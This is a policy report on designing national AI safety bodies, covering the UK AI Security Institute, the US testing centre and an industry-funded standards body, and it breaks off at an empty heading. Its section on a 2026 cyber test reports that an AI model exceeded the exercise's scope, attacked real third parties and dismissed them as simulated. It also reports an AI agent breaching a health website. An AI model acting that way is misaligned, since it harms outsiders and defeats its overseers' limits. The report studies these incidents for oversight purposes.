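# A national AI safety agency: design options and remit

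## What a national AI body could do, and the forms it could take

A national AI body is a public organisation that a government sets up or adapts to deal with artificial intelligence across the country. Its remit is the set of tasks and subjects the government gives it. Some of these bodies test AI models, some can fine the companies that build or sell them, and others are meant to make existing regulators act consistently. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which test and study AI systems but cannot make or enforce rules, in November 2023. Other governments have since tried other designs, and Australia now plans a body that could penalise companies.

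Dedicated AI bodies are still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 144 institutions with a role in governing general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Of these, 53 were ministries or departments and 33 were sectoral regulators, which oversee one field such as medicines or finance. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and five of those had no enforcement powers.

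### The tasks

A government can choose from at least eight tasks.

- Testing models means running a model through exercises to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The British institute's early tests, as Araujo, Fort and Guest report in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), covered help with cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to act without supervision, and the ease with which users could get round a model's safeguards.
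- Writing standards turns such knowledge into instructions, for example on how to run a test or protect a model from theft. Companies may follow a standard voluntarily, or a law may oblige them to.
- Enforcing rules takes legal powers. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, takes the US drug regulator as a model. That agency can keep a product off the market until it passes review, issue binding rules and ban offenders from the industry. An AI law would also have to settle who counts as an AI company, since many retailers and banks build systems for their own use.
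- Coordinating regulators means getting them to share information, use the same definitions and agree on who handles a case that touches several fields.
- Running a regulatory sandbox means letting a company develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A test bed is a facility or real setting for trying out a technology, and it need not involve a regulator.
- Funding skills covers training courses, university places and help for firms that want to use AI.
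- Public education is for people who will never train as specialists but need to know what AI systems get wrong and where to turn when one treats them unfairly.
- Handling complaints starts from a person who says that an AI system harmed them. Staff check that the matter falls within their powers and gather the facts, then broker a settlement, issue a decision or pass the case on.

Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union's AI Office can take enforcement action based on its findings. Most of the laws and guidelines that call for safety testing don't specify what result would count as failure.

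Skills programmes and help for companies are forms of promotion, meaning government work to spread or develop AI. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, securing a share of AI's benefits is the more pressing half of policy, which helps explain why promotional tasks appear in plans for safety bodies. People have long disputed whether one agency should both promote and regulate an industry, and nuclear power and offshore oil are among the best-known cases.

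### Two meanings of safety

The scope of these tasks depends on what a government means by "safety". The narrow meaning comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023. It links particular safety risks to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and names deliberate misuse, loss of human control, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Araujo and colleagues defend this focus, arguing that existing agencies can deal with AI's effects in their own sectors, but that frontier models change so quickly that governments need specialists to keep up. Critics they cite reply that the focus neglects bias and fairness, and that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about its effects in real use.

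The wide meaning of "safety" covers any harm to people. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order since revoked, counted discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare among the harms of irresponsible AI. A common technical definition falls between the narrow and wide meanings. The US standards agency, NIST, calls a system safe if it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". Under that definition, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women might count as safe.

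Different AI harms call for different powers, as two cases show. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian health department website, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A body responding to such a breach needs engineers who can reconstruct what the agent did, prompt reports from the developer, and some power over a company based abroad. The second case is a system that screens job applications, which NAIAC (2023), an American advisory committee, took from IBM as an example of high-stakes AI. An applicant whom the system wrongly rejects needs somewhere to complain, access to the employer's records and a law against discrimination. The fault may lie in how the employer uses the system, which a test for knowledge of biological weapons would not reveal.

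A body that deals only with the first kind of harm can be small and technical. If it also deals with the second kind, it needs lawyers and caseworkers, and its work overlaps with that of existing regulators. Most safety institutes work on safety in the narrow sense, but the rules and guidelines in force or in draft lean towards the wide sense. In the provisions on risk assessment that Schwab and colleagues collected, fundamental rights appear 21 times and loss of control 11 times.

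### What existing bodies already do

Sectoral regulators have powers over the firms in their field and can often apply them to AI without a new law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has explained how its ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers AI, and the Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) says that leaving AI to such regulators works only if they have suitable authority and resources. Their powers are also limited to their own sector. A financial supervisor, for example, can give orders only to licensed firms. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Such gaps are a good argument for a central body that fills them but leaves the sectors to their existing regulators.

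Human rights bodies promote and monitor rights across all sectors, including in the government's own conduct, so their independence matters a great deal. The UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993) endorsed the Paris Principles, the international standard for that independence. Under the Principles, a constitution or statute must set out the institution's mandate, which should be as broad as possible. The institution may take up any question within its mandate on its own initiative, hear any person, obtain the documents it needs and publish its opinions. Its members serve for a fixed period and represent different parts of society, such as trade unions, professions and universities; government officials may take part only as advisers. It must have enough funding for its own staff and premises, free of financial control that could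 affect its independence. Handling individual complaints is optional.

Few AI bodies would pass this test. A minister can cut the budget of an institute inside the ministry, and the institute often has no mandate in law. If a government moved discrimination cases from a human rights body to such an institute, a less independent body would handle them.

For disability, Article 33 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also sets out how states should organise the convention's implementation and monitoring at home. The United Nations' *National implementation and monitoring* (2014) describes this level of detail as almost without precedent in a human rights treaty. Each state must name at least one focal point, an office inside government responsible for carrying out the convention, and must consider a mechanism to coordinate ministries. It must also have a framework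 to promote, protect and monitor the convention, with at least one independent mechanism that takes account of the Paris Principles. Disabled people and their organisations must take a full part in the monitoring.

"The disability body" can therefore mean two different offices. One is the focal point, which UN DESA's *Creating national institutions to implement and monitor the Convention* describes as advising ministers, drafting laws and arranging data collection. The other is the monitor, which checks whether the government keeps its promises. For monitoring, Germany relied on its human rights institution alone, Britain on several human rights and equality bodies, and Sweden on a human rights institution together with a statutory disability body, according to IHREC's *Establishing a Monitoring Framework in Ireland* (2016). An AI body that consults only the focal point hears the government's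 view of disability policy and may miss criticism of it.

According to the United Nations note, organisations of disabled people often rate the convention's coordination mechanisms as ineffective, usually because they have an unclear legal mandate, too little money and too few disabled members. A new coordinating body could face similar problems.

### The forms

Most of the bodies that governments have created or proposed take one of five forms. A country can have several at once, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a checklist for comparing countries, scores a coordinating body, an authority with legal powers over AI and a safety institute separately. The table shows the usual arrangements, but individual laws depart from them.

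| Form | Who appoints the head | Who pays | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | The minister or a senior official | The ministry | Only what the law already lets the ministry demand |
| Safety institute | The minister or the parent agency | The government | Nothing; companies give access by agreement |
| Statutory regulator | The government, under rules in an act of parliament | The government, companies through fees, or both | What the act lists, such as documents, tests, incident reports and fines |
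| Statutory coordinating body | The government, under rules in an act | The government | Cooperation from other regulators, if the act requires it; usually nothing from companies |
| Industry-funded body under public supervision | Its own board, sometimes with official approval | Companies, through fees | Compliance from its members, within rules that a public authority approves |

A body's place in government does not determine its powers. The EU AI Office is a unit inside the European Commission and, as *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) explains, has some freedom in practice but no legal independence. Yet the EU's AI Act lets it supervise and fine the makers of general-purpose models. Safety institutes also tend to sit inside ministries or their agencies, but without such powers. Araujo and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it kept the institutes small, expert and out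 of political fights over regulation. They also suggested that companies opened their models to testing partly because refusing might bring stricter measures.

Those institutes were less than a year old at the time. With three years of experience to go on, the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a harsher view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warning that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

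Outside the EU, almost no AI-specific regulators have enforcement powers yet. Schwab and colleagues found 31 AI-specific bodies, of which four have enforcement powers, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Australia's planned regulator would require companies to report security incidents and to allow independent evaluations of their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

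Funding is both a strength and a weakness of this form. Company fees pay for about 65 percent of the US drug regulator's work, according to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute. The agency negotiates those fees with the industry for five years at a time and reports back on how it spent them. The AI Now Institute sees this arrangement as a route to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The concern is greater for a body funded entirely by industry, where much depends on how closely the public authority supervises it.

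### Two early attempts to sort the options

Before any AI safety institute existed, Charlotte Stix, then a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, described four roles that an AI institution could have. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) applies each role to a hypothetical European AI agency.

A coordinator brings together the work of others and has no agenda of its own. It tends to amplify whatever its members already agree on, and each new topic leaves it fewer resources for the rest. An analyser collects data and looks for gaps in policy, but it depends on information from others, and whoever orders a study can narrow the question. A developer also drafts policies to fill those gaps, and Stix would give it a mandate that outlasts elections to do this. An investigator checks whether companies or governments follow the rules. Its usefulness depends largely on whether it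 can legally demand internal documents or has to rely on goodwill.

Stix expected real institutions to mix these roles. A body that wrote a rule knows what compliance looks like, so it may investigate well, but a large organisation may adapt more slowly than a network of small ones. The paper also warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices constrain later ones, and that a government that cannot run its own tests has to rely on companies' claims about what the technology can do. Both warnings still hold, and safety institutes later set out to solve the second problem. But the paper does not cover the enforcer, so it offers little help with the decision several parliaments now face. Skills funding and public education fit none of the four roles.

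The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, considered where in the government a new AI authority should go. Under its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), the authority would establish how to identify "high consequence" uses of AI. It would also review individual AI tools that might fall into that class, either directly or by supporting other regulators.

The memo compares three locations. A new standalone agency would gather expertise in one place and could look across the remits of different regulators. It would also cost the most, take the longest to set up and perhaps draw work away from agencies that know their sector. An office inside an existing department could start sooner and use its host's powers, but the host's habits would shape it and other agencies might not trust it to be neutral. A unit in the president's office would be more neutral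 but could not regulate. None of the three could bind the whole government, because American executive agencies and independent agencies cannot compel one another. That obstacle is specific to the United States; in many other countries, parliament could write a duty to cooperate into the act creating the body.

SCSP found that every staffing option has drawbacks. Permanent employees build up knowledge and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they are expensive and may lose touch with the industry. Fellows on short postings bring fresh expertise but might take one company's secrets back to a competitor. Outside contractors cost less but may not have enough time for a complex review. A publicly funded research centre would keep expertise close to government but might struggle to attract good people.

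The memo assumes that government should regulate AI by sector and by outcome, which favours existing regulators in the comparison. Three months later, SCSP's *Governance Fact Sheet* (2023) made the preference explicit by calling to "empower and modernize" those regulators. Reviews of particular uses would suit a hiring tool or a diagnostic system, but they fit a general-purpose model poorly because it has no single use to review. The first institutes to test the models themselves did not appear until five months after the memo.

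## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

Britain's safety institute has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. For most of its first three years the leading developers gave it access anyway, usually before a model's release. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold their new models from the institute, and Anthropic withheld at least one. Access returned within weeks, but both supporters and critics of voluntary testing could use the episode as evidence.

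### From safety to security

The government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that governments had until then left AI to existing regulators, which dealt with its uses but not its development. A 2023 white paper kept to that policy, though the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had raised doubts about it. Ministers responded to those doubts with an institute to monitor the risks and an international summit, but did not propose a law on the development of frontier AI.

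The institute's remit was broad at first. At the launch, ministers spoke of risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and to research whether people can keep control of AI systems. It also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office.

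The change left bias to Britain's equality and data protection regulators, which already had legal powers over it but much less money for AI. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had pointed to this imbalance five months earlier in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper it wrote with people from industry, universities and civil society. By then the government had allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI capabilities, and £400 million until the end of the decade to what became the AI Security Institute. In the same paper, the Tony Blair Institute cautioned against defining that body's role solely as national security, which is close to what the renaming did.

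A job applicant who suspects that a biased screening tool rejected her therefore has to go to one of those regulators. The AI Security Institute could still help with the case, since its staff know how to test models. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the law to give the staff a mandate to share relevant information with sectoral regulators, which could also use the AI Security Institute's tools and access to models. Parliament has not passed such a law, so the AI Security Institute can choose whether to help.

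### How the institute works

A developer agrees to share a model, normally before release, and the institute's staff test what it can do and how easily someone could misuse it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. It also wrote Inspect, a free software framework for such tests, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

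The institute answers to ministers, and in November 2026 its two directors wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described companies using AI to build their next models. In passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, the directors said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it (transcribed in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but no statute guaranteed its right to do so if he had preferred to keep the letter private.

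The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical staff. Its current budget is less clear. The £400 million allocation works out at roughly £60 million a year, but in November 2026 the government added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives no separate figure for the institute.

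If a company refuses to share a model, the institute can't demand access, delay the release or impose a fine. It can test the public version, if there is one, but by then any dangerous flaw has already reached users. Companies also have no duty to tell the institute about incidents, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out.

### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It set the model a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The testers had also deliberately left internet access on, which was their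 standard practice at the time.

In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report on 4 August and has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

The Institute's researchers then rebuilt the test in simulation to find out why the model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the real target relies on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

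The nine-in-43 figure comes from a single challenge with the safeguards off, so it does not show how often the public version of a model would do the same. The result is more useful as evidence about control, because a test meant to measure hacking ability also showed that the model was ready to harm outsiders. A score for hacking ability alone would not have shown this. Järviniemi and colleagues advise other evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

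The incident also shows that an institute testing dangerous models can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. The institute investigated its own test and Anthropic investigated its own model, so each had an interest in the findings. A government setting up a testing institute could name a separate body to investigate the institute's accidents.

### The record of access in autumn 2026

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had for the first time left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, which is probably why Anthropic left it out.

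An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it restricted the model to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on wider access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

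On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn its request. American developers could again give the institute early access without defying their government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of them.

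Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press report of the White House request and the report of its withdrawal. The gap was longer for Anthropic because it had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. If a developer releases a model during such a gap, the model reaches users without being tested by the institute.

### The measures of 12 October 2026

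The government announced a set of security measures on the same day it confirmed that testing had resumed. The table draws on Narayan's speech and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

| Measure | Effect on the institute |
|---|---|
| Wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots that helped fix over 1,000 | No new task; three ministers lead the work |
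| Possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including reports of serious AI incidents and near misses | None so far; the government had still to work out the details |
| Preparation for major incidents involving AI agents | A new task, which it shares with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Work on technical standards for AI | A larger task, with an international side |
| Tests of the latest models | An existing task, resumed |
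| Support for AI verification, meaning ways to check claims about how developers built and tested a system | None so far; details to follow |

Two of the measures change the institute's work, but none gives it new powers to compel developers. The work on AI agents moves it from studying models towards helping in an emergency. The Cabinet Office warned that such an emergency could unfold faster and spread wider than the ones governments usually prepare for. Responders would need to know quickly which model was involved and what it had done, and the institute would still have to ask the developer for much of that information.

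The institute's work on standards may prove more important in the long run. Burnham has since promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. If a later law made such standards binding, the institute would have written many of the rules companies had to follow, despite having no legal powers itself.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords at the time (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, covers data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties fall mainly on the organisations that an AI agent might attack. Unless the amendments go further, a hospital would have to report a breach, but the developer of the agent that caused it might not have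 to.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on who has to report, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. She also wanted organisations to monitor agents while they run, because many breaches are discovered only months later. Her company sells security products and stands to gain from such a requirement, but the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health website did go unreported for months.

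On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. Under one, independent experts would check whether developers are managing the risks, and he told parliament's Liaison Committee that the experts might work inside the companies. But his government still relied on consent, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

### Whether the institute needs the law behind it

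Supporters of a narrow, voluntary institute can point out that ministers created the UK's without waiting for an act of parliament, and that its staff can change a test as soon as they find a fault in it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it also attracted top technical people, although private companies pay more. They want it to protect those people's time by not funding research or leading the use of AI in public services.

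The third advantage is that companies trust the institute. The Tony Blair Institute compared it with Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the US standards agency, NIST, which are respected for their technical skill and do not regulate. According to the position paper, the AI institute would lose that standing if it became a regulator. Companies that expected fines would have a reason to show the institute's testers as little as possible.

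The Tony Blair Institute did, however, recommend a statutory body with operational freedom and limited political control. It cited as a warning the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body that was meant to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result. It also supported making companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, but advised against copying them directly into an act. In its view, Parliament should leave technical details such as thresholds and the terms of model access to expert bodies, and should at first exempt developers with few resources. It said a separate regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary, and ministers could hold powers in the interim.

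Ritchie and colleagues went further in 2025 and proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. In such a system, the law sets general duties, such as managing serious risks, and the regulator decides what they require as the technology changes. General duties go out of date more slowly than fixed technical limits, but companies know less about what will satisfy the regulator. The regulator also needs staff who can judge a developer's safety measures. In Britain, many of the people with that skill already work at the institute, so a new regulator would have to borrow them, hire them away or train its own.

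The government elected in 2024 had promised legislation to close the gap. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it listed include statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally before release, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. If parliament granted only statutory access, the institute could insist on seeing a dangerous model but could not keep it off the market.

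The events of autumn 2026 are evidence against relying on trust alone. The companies had cooperated for years, and Anthropic published its own study of the Mythos 5 incident alongside the institute's, but the institute still lost access when the companies' own government objected. The record on speed is mixed. Britain regained access within weeks, much faster than parliament could have passed a law, but it had lost access just as quickly. The episode provides little evidence about recruitment, although specialists who joined to study the newest models would have less reason to stay if the institute often lacked access to them.

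A legal power might not have worked in September either. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Anthropic would have faced a British order to share the model and an American request to withhold it. A law requiring a test before a model went on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to organisations in the United States. A broader law, such as one that applied to any developer with other business in Britain, would have covered the model but risked a dispute with Washington. Ritchie and colleagues observe that Britain has neither the United States' direct influence over the AI industry nor the European Union's power to shape markets.

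The case for a law is stronger where no foreign government stands in the way. Google DeepMind is based in London, within reach of a British regulator. A law could require any developer with customers in Britain to report incidents there, and could let a regulator act when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. These powers don't have to belong to the institute. The Tony Blair Institute took as its model the National Data Guardian, an independent office that issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. Similarly, the AI institute could keep testing and advising while a separate regulator demanded access and imposed penalties. Companies might still become more guarded if they knew test results could reach the regulator, so the law would have to say which results the institute must pass on.

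Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access by giving it more to do. They want it to help British assurance firms, which check AI systems for other companies, and to draw up requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify the firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a figure of 12,500 jobs in the assurance industry and see room for growth, so the institute would also be promoting an industry whose requirements it helps set. This conflict of interest is milder than if it promoted AI developers, and leaving certification to another body reduces it further. Staff time may be the greater difficulty, since the same hundred or so specialists now also have to prepare for incidents and write international standards.

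## The United States: a government testing centre and a proposed industry-funded standards body

The American counterpart of Britain's institute has had three names in three years. It tests models for the government with about an eighth of the British institute's budget and has no more power over companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that could eventually keep untested models off the American market. The White House considered the idea, then left the companies to organise themselves.

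### The government's testing centre

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST in the Commerce Department. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to give it details of their models and follow the government's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, and its work shifted towards national security. In autumn 2026, after Trump had decided that the government would call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

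The centre gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST promised tests before release and research on AI security. The centre can also test models after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions show testers what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards.

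The centre also works with companies that build tests. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, it developed a chemistry test called DualChem with Scale AI, an American testing and data company. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

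Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in advance, but this also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. The government chose the test's subject, but Scale sells testing and hopes to build similar tests in other fields. In 2025, Meta bought almost half of Scale, which gave a developer of frontier models a financial interest in a firm that writes tests for the government.

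The centre has $10 million a year for all this work. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's head would run the centre for the time being. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

By August the testing centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began to ask why. ABC News contrasts this with the American road safety agency, which publishes its crash-test data and uses them to set standards. Also in August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the document by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without published results, neither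 a hospital choosing a model nor its regulator can learn anything from the government's tests.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect the change to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. But the centre would have little protection against such an arrangement, because a department created it and can rename it at will.

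### FINRA and the Hassabis plan

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who work in the industry and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its members fund it through fees.

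Americans call such a body a self-regulatory organisation, though the term understates the government's role. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it on FINRA's board. Members have a strong reason to obey FINRA because a broker it expels can't simply carry on without it.

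Hassabis published his plan for AI on 14 July 2026. It has five main steps:

1. AI companies fund a standards body led by the United States. The body writes benchmarks for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).
2. A developer submits each frontier model up to 30 days before release.
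3. The body tests the model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for the ability to deceive people.
4. If it finds major risks, it can coordinate a slowdown in development across the industry, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports.
5. Taking part is voluntary at first. Once the process has proved itself, it becomes a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

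The fifth step would turn the body into a regulator. FINRA can discipline brokers because Congress made membership compulsory, and an AI body would probably need a similar law to bar a model from the American market. Without one, a company that disliked the body's results could leave. A coordinated slowdown would also need government backing, since competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

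Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other AI companies and European officials, and wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who welcomed the idea. Their support is weak evidence that the plan would protect the public. Large companies can bear a month of tests for each model more easily than small competitors can, and they may expect a body they pay for to be more lenient than a government regulator.

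### From a draft order to self-regulation

When the plan appeared, the administration was already negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The talks built on a June executive order, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was also considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the proposal, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), technology leaders had complained that the government's recent steps to slow the release of advanced models were arbitrary.

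The proposal got as far as a draft executive order, which then stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

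OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for pre-release tests, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors, but the companies have not set out any enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

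The working group had also not decided whether the body would run tests itself, or how it would share the work with the government's centre. Some members thought the centre had too few resources for increasingly complex tests. 李 adds that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. But some people in the industry feared that the standards would later become a barrier to those developers.

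| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Thousands of securities firms | Developers of frontier models | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | The SEC, in the White House version | None |
| Can a company stay out? | Not if it trades for the public | At first; later only by staying off the US market | Yes |

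Later in September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) agreed on a voluntary accord. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly to set standards, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* treats as an important concession by Trump. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions open.

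In early October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and told AI companies to report incidents. It has 120 days, which would end around mid-February 2027. Its three committees cover incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement, according to 杨's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an existing regulator, leads the enforcement committee. On 20 October Clayton promised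 recommendations soon but gave no date.

The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that Clayton will let the six companies form a self-regulatory body and will consider whether the government needs new powers over it. Only Congress could create a body as strong as FINRA, and it moved slowly on AI before the November elections. The accord and the centre's testing agreements are still voluntary.

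### Five problems with the FINRA model

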